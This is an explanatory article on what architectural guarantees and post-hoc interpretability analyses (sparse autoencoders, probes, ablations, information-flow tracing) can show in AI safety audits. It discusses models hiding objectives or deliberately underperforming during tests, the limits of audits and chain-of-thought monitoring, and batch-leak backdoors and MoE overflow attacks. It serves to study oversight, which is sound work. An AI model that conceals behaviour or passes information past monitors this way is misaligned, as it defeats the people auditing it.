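# Guarantees from a neural network's architecture and explanations from later analysis: what each can show in a safety audit

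## What a network's wiring can guarantee and what a later analysis can explain

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Developers choose the network's layout and training procedure, training sets its numbers (billions of them in a large language model), and the result often works without anyone knowing how. Tests show how the network behaves on the inputs the testers tried. Safety auditors, who examine whether people can rely on a model, often have to vouch for more than that, such as how it behaves on untested inputs or that it doesn't use some piece of information. They need evidence from inside the network to support such claims.

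Engineers can supply some evidence for a safety audit in advance by building the network so that information cannot pass between certain parts. This guarantee holds whatever the parts learn, but it doesn't show what they represent. Researchers can also analyze a trained network to work out what its parts represent, but the analysis usually leaves some of the network's activity unexplained, and the computation it describes may differ from the one the network runs. An auditor has to determine which of these limitations weakens a given safety claim more before trusting either kind of evidence.

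### Inside a transformer

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps called layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sums, such as replacing every negative value with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input, so they change with the input. A neuron is a single slot in a layer that holds one activation.

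Nearly all large language models use an architecture called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the stream as a shared channel that each component reads from and adds its result to. At any depth, the stream therefore holds the token's starting values plus everything earlier components have added.

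Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give the others and brings over a weighted mix of their information. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process one token at a time and contain most of what researchers call a model's neurons.

This sharing makes an ordinary transformer hard to audit. With a common stream, almost any component has an information path to almost any later one, meaning a chain of connections through which a change in the first can affect the second. Most language models do have one firm barrier, a mask that stops each token from reading the tokens after it, so later text cannot alter the activations at an earlier word.

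The basic experiment on a trained network is ablation, in which a researcher removes or freezes a part by overwriting its activations with zeros, their average, or values from a run on another input, then observes what changes. If the output gets worse, the part mattered for that input. If the output stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because models often have several ways to produce the same output and another component may have compensated for the missing one.

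Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. It could do this by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. The concepts would then interfere slightly with one another, and each neuron would take part in many of them.

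People often confuse superposition with polysemanticity, which prompted a LessWrong post titled *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Researchers have observed polysemantic neurons, and superposition is a hypothesis about why they occur. Barez and colleagues regard it as unproven for large language models, and they cite work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

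### Parts by design and parts found afterwards

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, call a design intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that altering a part directly alters the output. A simple example is the concept bottleneck, a model that must first predict a list of human-named concepts and then decide from that list alone. The bottleneck tends to reduce accuracy because it discards whatever the list leaves out. Some designers therefore add a side channel for unnamed information, which recovers performance but means the decision no longer depends only on the named concepts.

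Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, apply the separation throughout a language model. They split the residual stream in two, so that only attention writes to one part and only the MLPs write to the other. In the strictest version, each head also has its own block of weights, with no connections between blocks. In small models of about 29 million parameters, this version raised prediction error on held-out text by about 8%. A looser version, which lets heads exchange content through a single number per pair of heads, raised it by 2.5%.

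Even in the strict version, each head computes its attention weights from both streams in full, so content in one head's block can still change which tokens another head copies from. The heads are therefore not fully isolated, and finding out what the wiring does guarantee requires a derivation.

When a network wasn't built in parts, the usual tool is a post-hoc decomposition, which divides its activations or weights into parts for analysis. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Training rewards it for reconstructing each activation accurately with few features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with between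 80 and 320 features active at once. A person or another language model labels each feature by reading the passages on which it is most active and describing what it represents or does.

In symbols, with x for the activation:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + r

Each d is a feature's direction, and each z is that feature's strength on this input, which is zero for nearly all features. An offset that is the same for every input can count as one more term. The last term, r, is the remainder, so the activation equals the sum of the features plus r. This equation holds for any dictionary, even a random one, because r is defined as whatever the features leave out. The equation alone is therefore no evidence that the features are right. Whether they are right depends on how big r is, how it affects later layers, and whether the features correspond to anything the network uses.

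A transcoder applies the same idea to a step of the computation instead of a state. It takes the input to a layer, usually an MLP, and predicts the layer's output using a small number of active features. Researchers can then replace the layer with the transcoder and trace how features in one layer affect features in the next. Here the remainder is the difference between the layer's true and predicted outputs.

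An analyst can study an MLP's activations without training a sparse autoencoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons make as sparse a set of parts as sparse autoencoder features do, which weakens the common assumption that neurons are too entangled to be useful for analysis. Describing the activations by the MLP's own neurons leaves no reconstruction error, but the analyst still has to label the neurons.

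### Two gaps, in one small example

Suppose a company uses a network to score customer complaints for urgency. Branch A reads the message. Branch B reads the sender's account record. Each branch has its own weights, and the last step adds their scores:

urgency = A(message) + B(record)

No connection runs from the record into branch A, so changing the record cannot change any activation in branch A. This is a structural guarantee because it holds for every message, every record and every setting of the weights that the design allows. It would still hold if the company retrained the whole network on new data, as long as the wiring and the inputs to each branch stayed the same.

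The wiring leaves open what branch A computes, and so what its output means. The branch might score anger, count capital letters, or guess from the spelling whether the writer is a native speaker. It might even work out something that the record contains, if the message carries clues to it, because the guarantee covers only the path from the record and not other ways of learning the same fact.

Suppose an ordinary network does the same job, with the message and the record feeding one shared stream. An analyst trains a sparse autoencoder on it and finds a feature that is active on furious messages. Turning the feature up raises the urgency score. "This feature tracks anger" is then a reasonable label, and researchers have reported similar findings in real models. An April 2026 paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, which carries Anthropic's interpretability research, described representations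 of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they influence the model's outputs.

But suppose the company wants to be sure that the account record has no effect on how the network processes the message. The anger feature can't show this because it accounts for only part of the activation. The rest also affects the score, including a part that nobody has labelled, and the record may be acting through that part. In the branched network, the company can answer the same question without analysing activations.

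Building a network from smaller parts does not by itself reveal what each part computes. *Interpretable by Construction*, a progress report on LessWrong, describes a language model built from many tiny "experts", only a few of which act on any token. Pools of experts came to specialize in subjects such as code and biomedical text, although nobody assigned them those subjects. The project's author still considers the main goal unmet, because knowing which inputs tend to activate an expert is different from knowing what it computes.

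A commenter on the post raised another difficulty. One unit might mean "dog" when active alone and another "cat", while both together mean "bird". Labelling the units one at a time would then produce two sensible labels that are wrong whenever both units are active.

### Three things called completeness

Researchers call an explanation complete in at least three senses: its parts add up exactly to the original activations, the network gives the same outputs when it runs on the parts alone, or every part has a correct label. An auditor who reads "complete" in a report and assumes the wrong sense can seriously misjudge what the explanation shows.

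Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, use separate measures for different senses of completeness. Their reconstruction error compares the rebuilt activations with the originals. Their fidelity error compares the network's outputs on the rebuilt activations with its original outputs. Their "model completeness" is a weaker condition, which requires only that some function could recover the original outputs from the parts. Exact reconstruction ensures both fidelity and model completeness, because the later layers receive the same input as before. It does not show that the concepts' labels are correct, and Kůr and colleagues state that the meaning of the concepts needs its own evaluation. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) similarly distinguishes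 explanations that reflect what a network does from explanations that people can understand.

When the reconstruction is only approximate, it can satisfy one of these senses and fail another. Suppose an activation in the complaints network consists of two numbers, (10, 1), and the analyst's only feature, anger, accounts for the 10. The remainder is (0, 1), about 1% of the activation's squared length. If the next layer uses only the second number and flags the message whenever it exceeds 0.5, then running the network on the anger feature alone loses the flag, even though the reconstruction is nearly complete. If the next layer uses only the first number, the output doesn't change, and it wouldn't change even if the remainder were (0, 50).

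The analyst could instead take the two neurons as the parts. These parts add up exactly, and every later layer behaves as before, but nobody has learned what either neuron's value means. A dictionary whose only entry is the anger feature can be correctly labeled and still leave most of the network unexplained.

Real decomposition methods can also reconstruct activations fairly well from mostly wrong parts. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so that they could check the answer, and trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on them with the correct dictionary size and sparsity level. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all from among the most common,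 and the best recovered 43%. Because 71% is far from a full account, the experiment doesn't show how much a near-perfect reconstruction would prove.

Behaviour can fail even where the parts are readable. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with transcoder features, many of which had clear interpretations. The altered model's top choice for the next token matched the original's on about 50% of prompts. (They had picked prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.)

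To study individual prompts, Ameisen and colleagues then restored the match between their replacement model and the original. They added the missing remainder back at each layer and held the attention patterns at their original values, which made every activation and output agree exactly with the original model's on that prompt. They warn that the two models may still use different mechanisms. To test whether the mechanisms match, a property they call mechanistic faithfulness, they disturb both models in the same way and compare the responses. The corrected model reproduces the original's output, but the correction terms it relies on have no labels.

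## Stating the safety claim: something is present, or something is absent

Whether unlabelled activity in a network matters depends on what the auditor wants to claim. A presence claim is that the model contains or does a certain thing, such as "The complaints network has a feature that tracks anger and raises the urgency score." One verified instance establishes it, even if nobody understands the rest of the network. An absence claim, such as "The account record never affects how the network processes the message," covers every input, layer, token position and model version in its scope. One exception in that scope makes it false, and the exception could be in activity that nobody has labelled.

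With S for the scope and P(s) for "the thing happens in case s", the two forms are:

presence: P(s) is true for at least one s in S

absence: P(s) is false for every s in S

A claim that something is present is the negation of a claim that it is absent, so a single verified instance proves the first and refutes the second. Checking case by case can confirm an absence claim only when its scope is small. An auditor could take 500 past complaints, swap each sender's record for another and check that the scores stay the same, but the result would hold only for those complaints and swaps. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different messages of 100 tokens, so a claim about all of them needs an argument that doesn't depend on checking each one.

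Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, compare 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and argue that such rules now call for evidence that something is absent, such as hidden objectives. They consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a model has a capability or to put bounds on its bias, but insufficient to show the absence of hidden objectives or deception.

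### Four absence claims, from narrow to broad

"The model doesn't use this information" can mean at least four things, and they need very different evidence. Suppose the company worries that its complaints network favours customers who pay for a premium account.

| Absence claim | In the complaints network | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No information path | Nothing in the account record can reach the part that reads the message | A derivation from the wiring |
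| No representation | The network's internal state is the same whether or not the customer is premium | A comparison that loses nothing of the state |
| A representation that is never used | The state reflects premium status, but this never changes the score | Interventions on every route to the output, across the whole scope |
| No such behaviour | The network never favours premium customers, by any mechanism | An argument that covers all inputs and all mechanisms |

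The claims progress from one about a single connection to one about everything the model does, but proving one doesn't always prove the next. Cutting the network off from the record doesn't stop it from guessing premium status from the message. Even a network with no representation of premium status could favour premium customers by rewarding formal spelling, if those customers write more formally.

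The claim about information paths is a structural guarantee, and it is the only claim an auditor can check without knowing what training produced. A single open path refutes it, even if the trained network sends nothing along that path.

### When a probe finds nothing

Claims that a model has no representation of something usually rest on probes. A probe is a small model, often a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict a fact from another network's activations. If it predicts premium status well on new examples, the activations carry information about that status. If it fails, the information may still be there, though an auditor might conclude that it isn't.

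Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, shows why that conclusion doesn't follow. Write φ(s) for the model's internal state on input s, and p for the probe, so that p(φ(s)) is the probe's reading. Mahran's Corollary 16 begins:

if p(φ(s₁)) ≠ p(φ(s₂)), then φ(s₁) ≠ φ(s₂)

A probe is a function, so it always gives the same reading for the same state. If two inputs produce different readings, the model's states for them must therefore differ. But if the probe gives the same reading for two different states that the model can produce, equal readings don't show whether the model distinguishes the two inputs.

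An example with four states shows this. Suppose the complaints network's state is a pair of numbers (a, b) and the probe reads only the first, so p(a, b) = a. The table compares a network that registers premium status with one that doesn't.

| Input | State, premium registered | State, premium not registered | Probe reading for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm message, standard account | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
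| Calm message, premium account | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Furious message, standard account | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Furious message, premium account | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |

The probe correctly shows that both networks distinguish calm messages from furious ones. Its readings on premium status are identical for the two networks on every input, so the auditor could never tell which network they have by collecting more data from the same probe.

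The exception is a probe that loses no information, such as q(a, b) = 2a + b, which gives the four states different readings (0, 1, 2 and 3). If q returns the same number for a standard and a premium account, the states are equal, and the auditor has shown that this part of the network doesn't distinguish them. Mahran adds that the proof covers only the representation that the probe reads, so premium status might still be present at another layer or token position.

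Probes on real models rarely give every internal state a different reading. A weighted sum that turns thousands of activations into one score gives a vast number of states the same score. Two states can also have identical sparse autoencoder feature strengths and differ only in the part of the activations that the features don't reconstruct.

An auditor could avoid the loss by comparing the complete activations, but in an ordinary language model this will almost always find a difference. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in standard transformers that read text from left to right, different prompts almost surely produce different final states at the last token. The state depends so smoothly on the weights that, for any two prompts, the weight settings that give them the same state either include every possible setting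 or have zero volume. At least one setting gives the prompts different states, so the set must have zero volume. Random starting weights therefore fall outside it with probability one, and ordinary training never moves them into it. Billions of comparisons on six language models found no two prompts with the same state. The theorem doesn't cover some deliberate choices, such as rounding the weights to a coarse grid or using non-smooth activation functions.

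If the account record is in the prompt of such a model, the literal claim that the final state contains no trace of it is almost certainly false. The auditor has to make a much weaker but testable claim, such as "no linear probe recovers premium status from layer 12 better than chance". The message branch of the branched network from the previous section satisfies the literal claim because it never receives the record.

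### Present but never used

How well a probe can read information from a network does not reliably show whether that information affects the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer (a transformer that processes images as a grid of patches) to count simple shapes. They then copied activations from a run on one image into a run on another and checked whether the count changed. Some information that a probe could read had no effect on the count, while some that a probe read poorly determined it.

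In the last layers, probes predicted the total count with over 90% accuracy from the activations of patches containing shapes, but replacing those activations didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes were less accurate, but when Huang and Chang copied one shape's activations from a two-shape image into an image containing only that shape, the answer changed from one to two. An auditor who trusted the weaker probe results would have dismissed activations that could change the answer.

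To claim that a representation is never used, then, an auditor has to intervene on it, and even then the result can mislead. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, the model must know the most recently opened bracket that is still open. A probe could also predict the depth (the number of open brackets), with a correlation of about 0.67 in harder versions of the task. Removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4.

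When Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the attention calculation, they found that the depth and distance directions help determine where the crucial link points. So although their ablation makes it look as if the model stores this representation and ignores it, the result supports only the claim that the model can do without these directions in the residual stream.

Backup routes add to the problem because they can hide an ablation's effect. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) call this overdetermination in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and consider it common in neural networks. To rule it out, the auditor would have to remove parts in combination, and 30 parts have more than a billion combinations.

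A report of a null result should claim no more than the intervention supports. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the small language model GPT-2, tested whether one feature caused a pattern in the model's errors. Ablating that feature in one layer gave a negative result. The paper concludes that this rules out only the simplest causal explanation. A group of features or an earlier layer could still be responsible.

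### No such behaviour, and the unexplained 0.1%

The broadest claim is that a model never behaves in a certain way, whatever the mechanism. Behavioural tests can't establish this for a model that might be hiding something because, as Seth and Sankarapu point out, a model that conceals a property during testing produces the same test results as a model without it.

In Mahran's formal version, a model that can make every distinction a weaker model can make could, in principle, copy the weaker model's behaviour exactly, so an evaluator who sees only behaviour could not tell them apart. The theorem shows that such a copy exists, but not that a real model would find it or use it. Still, a safety case based only on behaviour has to assume that the model is cooperating. One way around this is to alter the model. In experiments Mahran discusses, adding noise to the weights of models that were deliberately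 underperforming raised their scores.

Another is to look inside the model, where the main problem is the part that remains unexplained. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that reverse-engineers neural networks, once believed that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards against deception by advanced AI. In 2025 he argued that it probably can't. A researcher who finds no deceptive mechanism may have missed one, and nobody knows whether ruling one out would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. Nanda suspects that models combine some clean structure with a long tail of messy special-case rules. He guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but he isn't sure. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he no longer expects to be able to rule out deception by arguing that "there's not enough things I don't understand left to contain the deception".

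One reader answered that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the 0.1% that might contain a deceptive circuit. This reply is clever because researchers would then have to show only that the replacement contains only understood parts and still works well enough to be useful, rather than that the original model is free of deception.

Other readers doubted that anyone could do this. One estimated that the best existing explanations account for 20–50% of the small pieces of a model they try to explain. Another objection was that the "understood" part might not be understood at all, since a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction could carry extra information in the exact strengths of its features, or in features that don't quite mean what their labels suggest. Many rules that make sense individually could also combine in ways nobody foresaw.

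A different reply was that safety doesn't require proof that deception is absent, only knowledge of whether it is high and rising from one generation of models to the next, or low and falling. That would be an easier question, though it needs a measure that keeps tracking deception as models change. Another commenter worried that a system might do great harm in pursuit of an ordinary goal, with no hostile or deceptive thought for a search to find.

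The debate also leaves unclear what the 99.9% is a percentage of. If it is the share of activity that an explanation reconstructs, it provides little evidence about deception, because a small remainder can control the output, as in the earlier example of the lost flag. An auditor who wants a probability needs to know how often the audit finds a problem when there is one. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described his team's shift from seeking complete understanding to work it can check on current models.

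### How much doubt a clean audit removes

An audit's detection rate is the share of real problems it finds. This rate and the prior, an estimate of how likely a problem was before the audit, determine how much a clean result should reassure anyone.

If 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden problem, the prior is 10%. An audit with a detection rate of 60% and no false alarms would catch 60 of the bad models and pass the other 40, along with all 900 good ones. Of the 940 models that pass, 40 have the problem, so a clean audit lowers the risk from 10% to 4.3%, or about one model in 23.

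In general, with prior π and detection rate d:

risk after a clean audit = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)]

To reduce the risk to 0.1% from the same prior, the audit can miss only about 0.9 of the 100 bad models, so it must detect about 99.1% of them. The result depends just as much on the prior, which is often little more than a judgement.

| Prior | Detection rate 60% | Detection rate 90% | Detection rate 99% |
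|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 29% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

Repeating the audit helps only if the repetitions fail independently. Six independent audits with a 60% detection rate would together reduce the risk from 10% to below 0.1%, but six audits with the same blind spot would leave it at 4.3%. Mahran proves a matching result for monitors. Adding a monitor lets the group distinguish more cases only if it separates two cases that the existing monitors together cannot. Six probes that all measure anger would still provide no information about premium status.

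Researchers can measure the detection rate only on models with known problems, so they plant hidden behaviours in models and then audit those models.

### False alarms and wrong labels

Claims of presence are easier to establish, but the instance found has to be real, so false alarms mainly weaken this kind of claim. Suppose the same audit also wrongly flags 10% of the good models. It would then flag 90 good models along with the 60 bad ones, so only 40% of its alarms would be correct. The chance that a model with a clean result is bad would rise only from 4.3% to 4.7%.

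Interpretability methods can produce many false positives. Méloux and colleagues take their title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. An analyst who tested 73,728 irrelevant features at the usual 5% threshold would expect about 3,700 to pass by chance.

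Méloux and colleagues produced a similar false finding in a randomly weighted version of BERT, an older language model. Some of its activations appeared to correlate with the sentiment of film reviews, although the network had learned nothing. They call this an easy case, because correcting for the number of tests removes the false finding. In the harder cases, an effect is large compared with chance but not compared with what the same method finds in a randomized network. They also cite work in which sparse autoencoders and circuit-finding methods gave plausible explanations of random networks. They recommend running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network and comparing the results to catch such cases.

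*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a statistical method to limit false discoveries. It compares each feature with an artificial counterpart that has similar statistics but no real connection to the task, and keeps the features that clearly outperform their counterparts. In a set of 129 features, this limits the expected share of false discoveries to 10%, or about 13 features. The method doesn't identify which features are false discoveries or check whether the features' labels are accurate.

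The label can be wrong even when the finding is well supported. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts whether a word is a noun or a verb. The probe may do this by recognizing individual words, since most words usually belong to one category. If so, its success is not evidence that the model represents grammatical categories. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, one person labeled the key feature "cryptographic keys" by their own judgement in a single pass.

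In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a higher-stakes label, truthfulness. They used a probe to read it from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B while the model was under instructions to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. With a sparse autoencoder, they listed the 100 features that the probe weighted most and the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only 12 features were on both lists, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

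They then ablated features to see how often the model's answer flipped. Ablating features that ranked high for both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. So some of what the probe detects affects the answer, but "honesty" would be a poor name for it. In a test on 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way, and the model's answers became no more accurate.

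## Working out what the wiring rules out

To show that the account record never reaches the part of the complaints network that reads the message, an auditor doesn't need labels, probes or test messages. The claim follows from the wiring, provided that the auditor has all of the wiring in view. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Draw the computation graph. Each point is a value that the network computes, and an arrow runs from value u to value v if the network uses u directly to compute v.
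2. List every input and every output. Inputs include stored memory, random numbers and anything else that can differ from one run to the next.
3. Trace every path forward from the input in question.
4. Conclude that a value cannot depend on that input if no path reaches it.

If part of the network runs repeatedly, each pass gets its own points in the graph, so no path returns to where it began.

To see why step 4 is sound, take two runs with the same weights that differ only in one input, X. List the network's values in an order that puts each one after the values it directly depends on. Every computed value v then has the form

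v = f(u₁, u₂, …, uₖ)

where the u's come earlier in the list. Suppose no path leads from X to v. Then no path leads from X to any of the u's either, because the arrow from that u to v would extend it into a path from X to v. Now go down the list. All the inputs except X are the same in both runs. The first computed value with no path from X depends only on values that are the same in both runs, so it is the same too. That holds for the next such value, and so on to the end of the list.

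This proof by induction never uses the values of the weights, which are part of f, so its conclusion still holds after retraining. However, a path shows only that influence is possible. If a network computes x − x, a path runs from x to the result, but the result is always zero. Tracing paths can therefore raise false alarms, but it cannot miss a dependence that is in the graph.

Computer security has relied on a similar idea since Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced non-interference. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, explains that one domain doesn't interfere with another if none of its actions can influence the outputs the other later sees. With secret input H, public input L and public output O, this means:

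O(L, H) = O(L, H′) for every L, H and H′

In the complaints network, H is the record, L is the message and O is the activations of branch A. No path runs from H to O, which is enough to establish the equation. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture notes on the 1982 paper, separates the policy, which sets the requirement, from the model, which describes the system. Verification shows that the model meets the policy, but not that it describes the real machine correctly. Most failed guarantees fail because the model does not match the machine.

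### A single shared step can join two branches

In the branched complaints network, every path from the record runs through branch B to the final sum, so the record can change the urgency score but not branch A's activations.

Suppose an engineer then adds normalisation, a routine step that rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. Nearly every transformer normalises its activations in every layer. Let x₁ be a value in branch A and x₂ a value in branch B, and let the new step divide both by their joint length:

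y₁ = x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂²)

Branch A receives 0.6 for (3, 4), which has length 5, and 1.0 for (3, 0), which has length 3. The message produced x₁ = 3 both times, so the difference comes entirely from the record. Anyone who knows that x₁ was 3 can calculate from 0.6 that x₂ was 4 or −4.

A complete graph shows the path from x₂ to y₁, with one arrow from x₂ to the length and another from the length to y₁. An auditor who drew the branches as two separate boxes and left out the rescaling would miss this path. Normalising each branch by its own length removes it.

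Real software has leaks of this kind. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, built a checker that tests whether one user's input can reach another user's output. It numbers the users and passes these numbers along the arrows of the graph. For each value, it keeps only the lowest and highest user numbers that have reached it, and it combines two values by the rule

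(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d))

A value that depends only on user 1 has the pair (1, 1). Combining it with one that depends only on user 2 gives (1, 2), where the unequal numbers mean that data from the two users has mixed. The numbers can't become equal again, because a later step never raises the minimum or lowers the maximum.

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It proved 361 free of leaks between users and found leaks in 269. It did neither for the other 1,050, because the method needs fixed-size arrays, a tracing rule for every operation and a model that processes batches.

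The leaks came from an operation that rounds activations to 256 levels to save computing power. It spaces the levels according to the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. If the values run from 0 to 2, an activation of 1.0 stays very close to 1.0. If another user's request raises the largest value to 200, the levels are 0.78 apart and the same activation becomes 0.78.

### Causal masks

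An ordinary transformer's main structural guarantee comes from the causal mask, which stops each token from reading later ones. Within a layer, attention at position t reads only positions up to t, and the MLP reads only position t. Information therefore cannot flow from a later position to an earlier one, no matter how many layers are stacked.

This argument applies to a model only if nothing besides attention moves information between tokens. Many recent models also move it in other ways, which the mask doesn't control. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, tested such models by changing only the last token and checking whether the activations at all earlier positions stayed exactly the same, as they should.

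A software library error let later text affect earlier positions in Zyphra's Zamba2-1.2B and Nvidia's Nemotron-H-8B. Both models process text in chunks, and the same three lines of code in the popular library combined the chunks along the wrong axis. The effect started exactly at the first chunk boundary (position 256 in Zamba2 and 128 in Nemotron-H). It also appeared in a copy of Zamba2 with random weights, so training wasn't the cause. Correcting the lines reduced the effect to exactly zero in both models. Kim and colleagues didn't test the faster code that production servers may use instead.

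They also inserted 192 leaks into eight other models. Inspecting the attention masks revealed none of them, while comparing activations traced every leak to the right layer.

A clean result from such a test can still be worthless. Kim and colleagues ran their first survey on 48-token texts, which are too short to fill a chunk, so Zamba2 would have passed. Three other models appeared clean because they had loaded incorrectly and gave the same output for every input. The team now accepts a clean result only if the test also detects a leak inserted into the same loaded model.

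Gradients have a different limitation. They measure how a value responds to tiny changes in an input, so a zero gradient at one input doesn't prove independence. For example, the rule that replaces negative values with zero has a gradient of zero at −1, but it passes 2 on unchanged.

### Additive models

An additive model gives each input its own function and adds the results:

y = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

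The branched complaints network has this form. No path runs from x₂ into f₁, so changing x₁ from a to b always changes y by f₁(b) − f₁(a), whatever the other inputs are. The design rules out every interaction between inputs. For example, the network can add a fixed bonus for premium customers, but it cannot give angry messages extra weight only when the customer is premium.

If a final step turns the sum into a probability, the guarantee covers only the sum, and the message's effect on the probability can depend on the record. With the standard S-shaped (logistic) function, adding 2 to a sum of 0 raises the probability from 50% to 88%, but adding 2 to a sum of 3 raises it only from 95% to 99%.

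### Expert routing

A mixture-of-experts model replaces an MLP with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Slightly simplified, the equation in Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, is

yₜ = Σᵢ zₜᵢ pₜᵢ Eᵢ(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the activation for token t, Eᵢ is expert i, and pₜᵢ is the weight the router gives that expert. The switch zₜᵢ is 1 if the router selects the expert for that token and 0 otherwise. When zₜᵢ is 0, the expert contributes exactly zero to that token in that layer.

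This guarantee is much weaker than "the expert had no influence on the answer". The expert may have been active on earlier tokens, and attention can carry its results forward. The router's choice can also pass on information from other tokens, because it depends on xₜ, which already contains that information. The choice depends on both the input and the trained weights, so an expert that stayed idle on a thousand texts might be active on the next.

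Some routers let information about later tokens through despite the causal mask. In expert-choice routing, each expert takes the highest-scoring tokens in a group, so whether it takes a given token depends on later tokens' scores. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) calculates that nine such layers, with an average of 2 of 16 experts active per token, could leak more than 50 bits per token about later text.

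Models do seem to use this path. When a 2-billion-parameter model was trained with groups of only 512 tokens, its prediction error dropped abnormally, and shuffling the tokens before grouping them removed the drop. Sun and colleagues remove the path by comparing each token's score with a threshold set during training and fixed afterwards, so other tokens don't affect the decision. In a 2.4-billion-parameter model, prediction error was 2.620 with the threshold and 2.621 with expert choice, so the guarantee did not reduce accuracy.

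Limits on expert capacity can also make the result for one token depend on other tokens. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) describes limits that drop tokens when too many go to the same expert. Suppose three tokens go to an expert that has room for two, and the one with the lowest score is dropped. A customer's token that scores 0.6 is kept if the other two score 0.9 and 0.5, but dropped if they score 0.9 and 0.8. If the other two come from other people's requests, those requests have changed the customer's result. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) showed in a toy model that an attacker could use this to alter predictions for other users in the same batch.

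### Limits on how much can pass

When a path has to stay open, the design can still limit how much information passes along it. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000 possible values, so it carries at most

log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits

and n tokens carry at most 15.6n bits. If two parts of a system can communicate only through written tokens, moving a one-gigabyte file between them takes at least 510 million tokens, whatever code the sender uses. By the same measure, the 50-bit leak in expert-choice routing is more than three times what a written token can hold.

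Limits like this are useful for claims about large amounts of information, but nearly useless for the claim that a network doesn't pass on premium status, because that takes only one bit.

### How much can happen between written tokens

Many language models work through a problem in writing, called the chain of thought, before they answer. While an ordinary transformer produces a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A late layer's result can return to the first layer only as a written token. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, where a monitor can read it.

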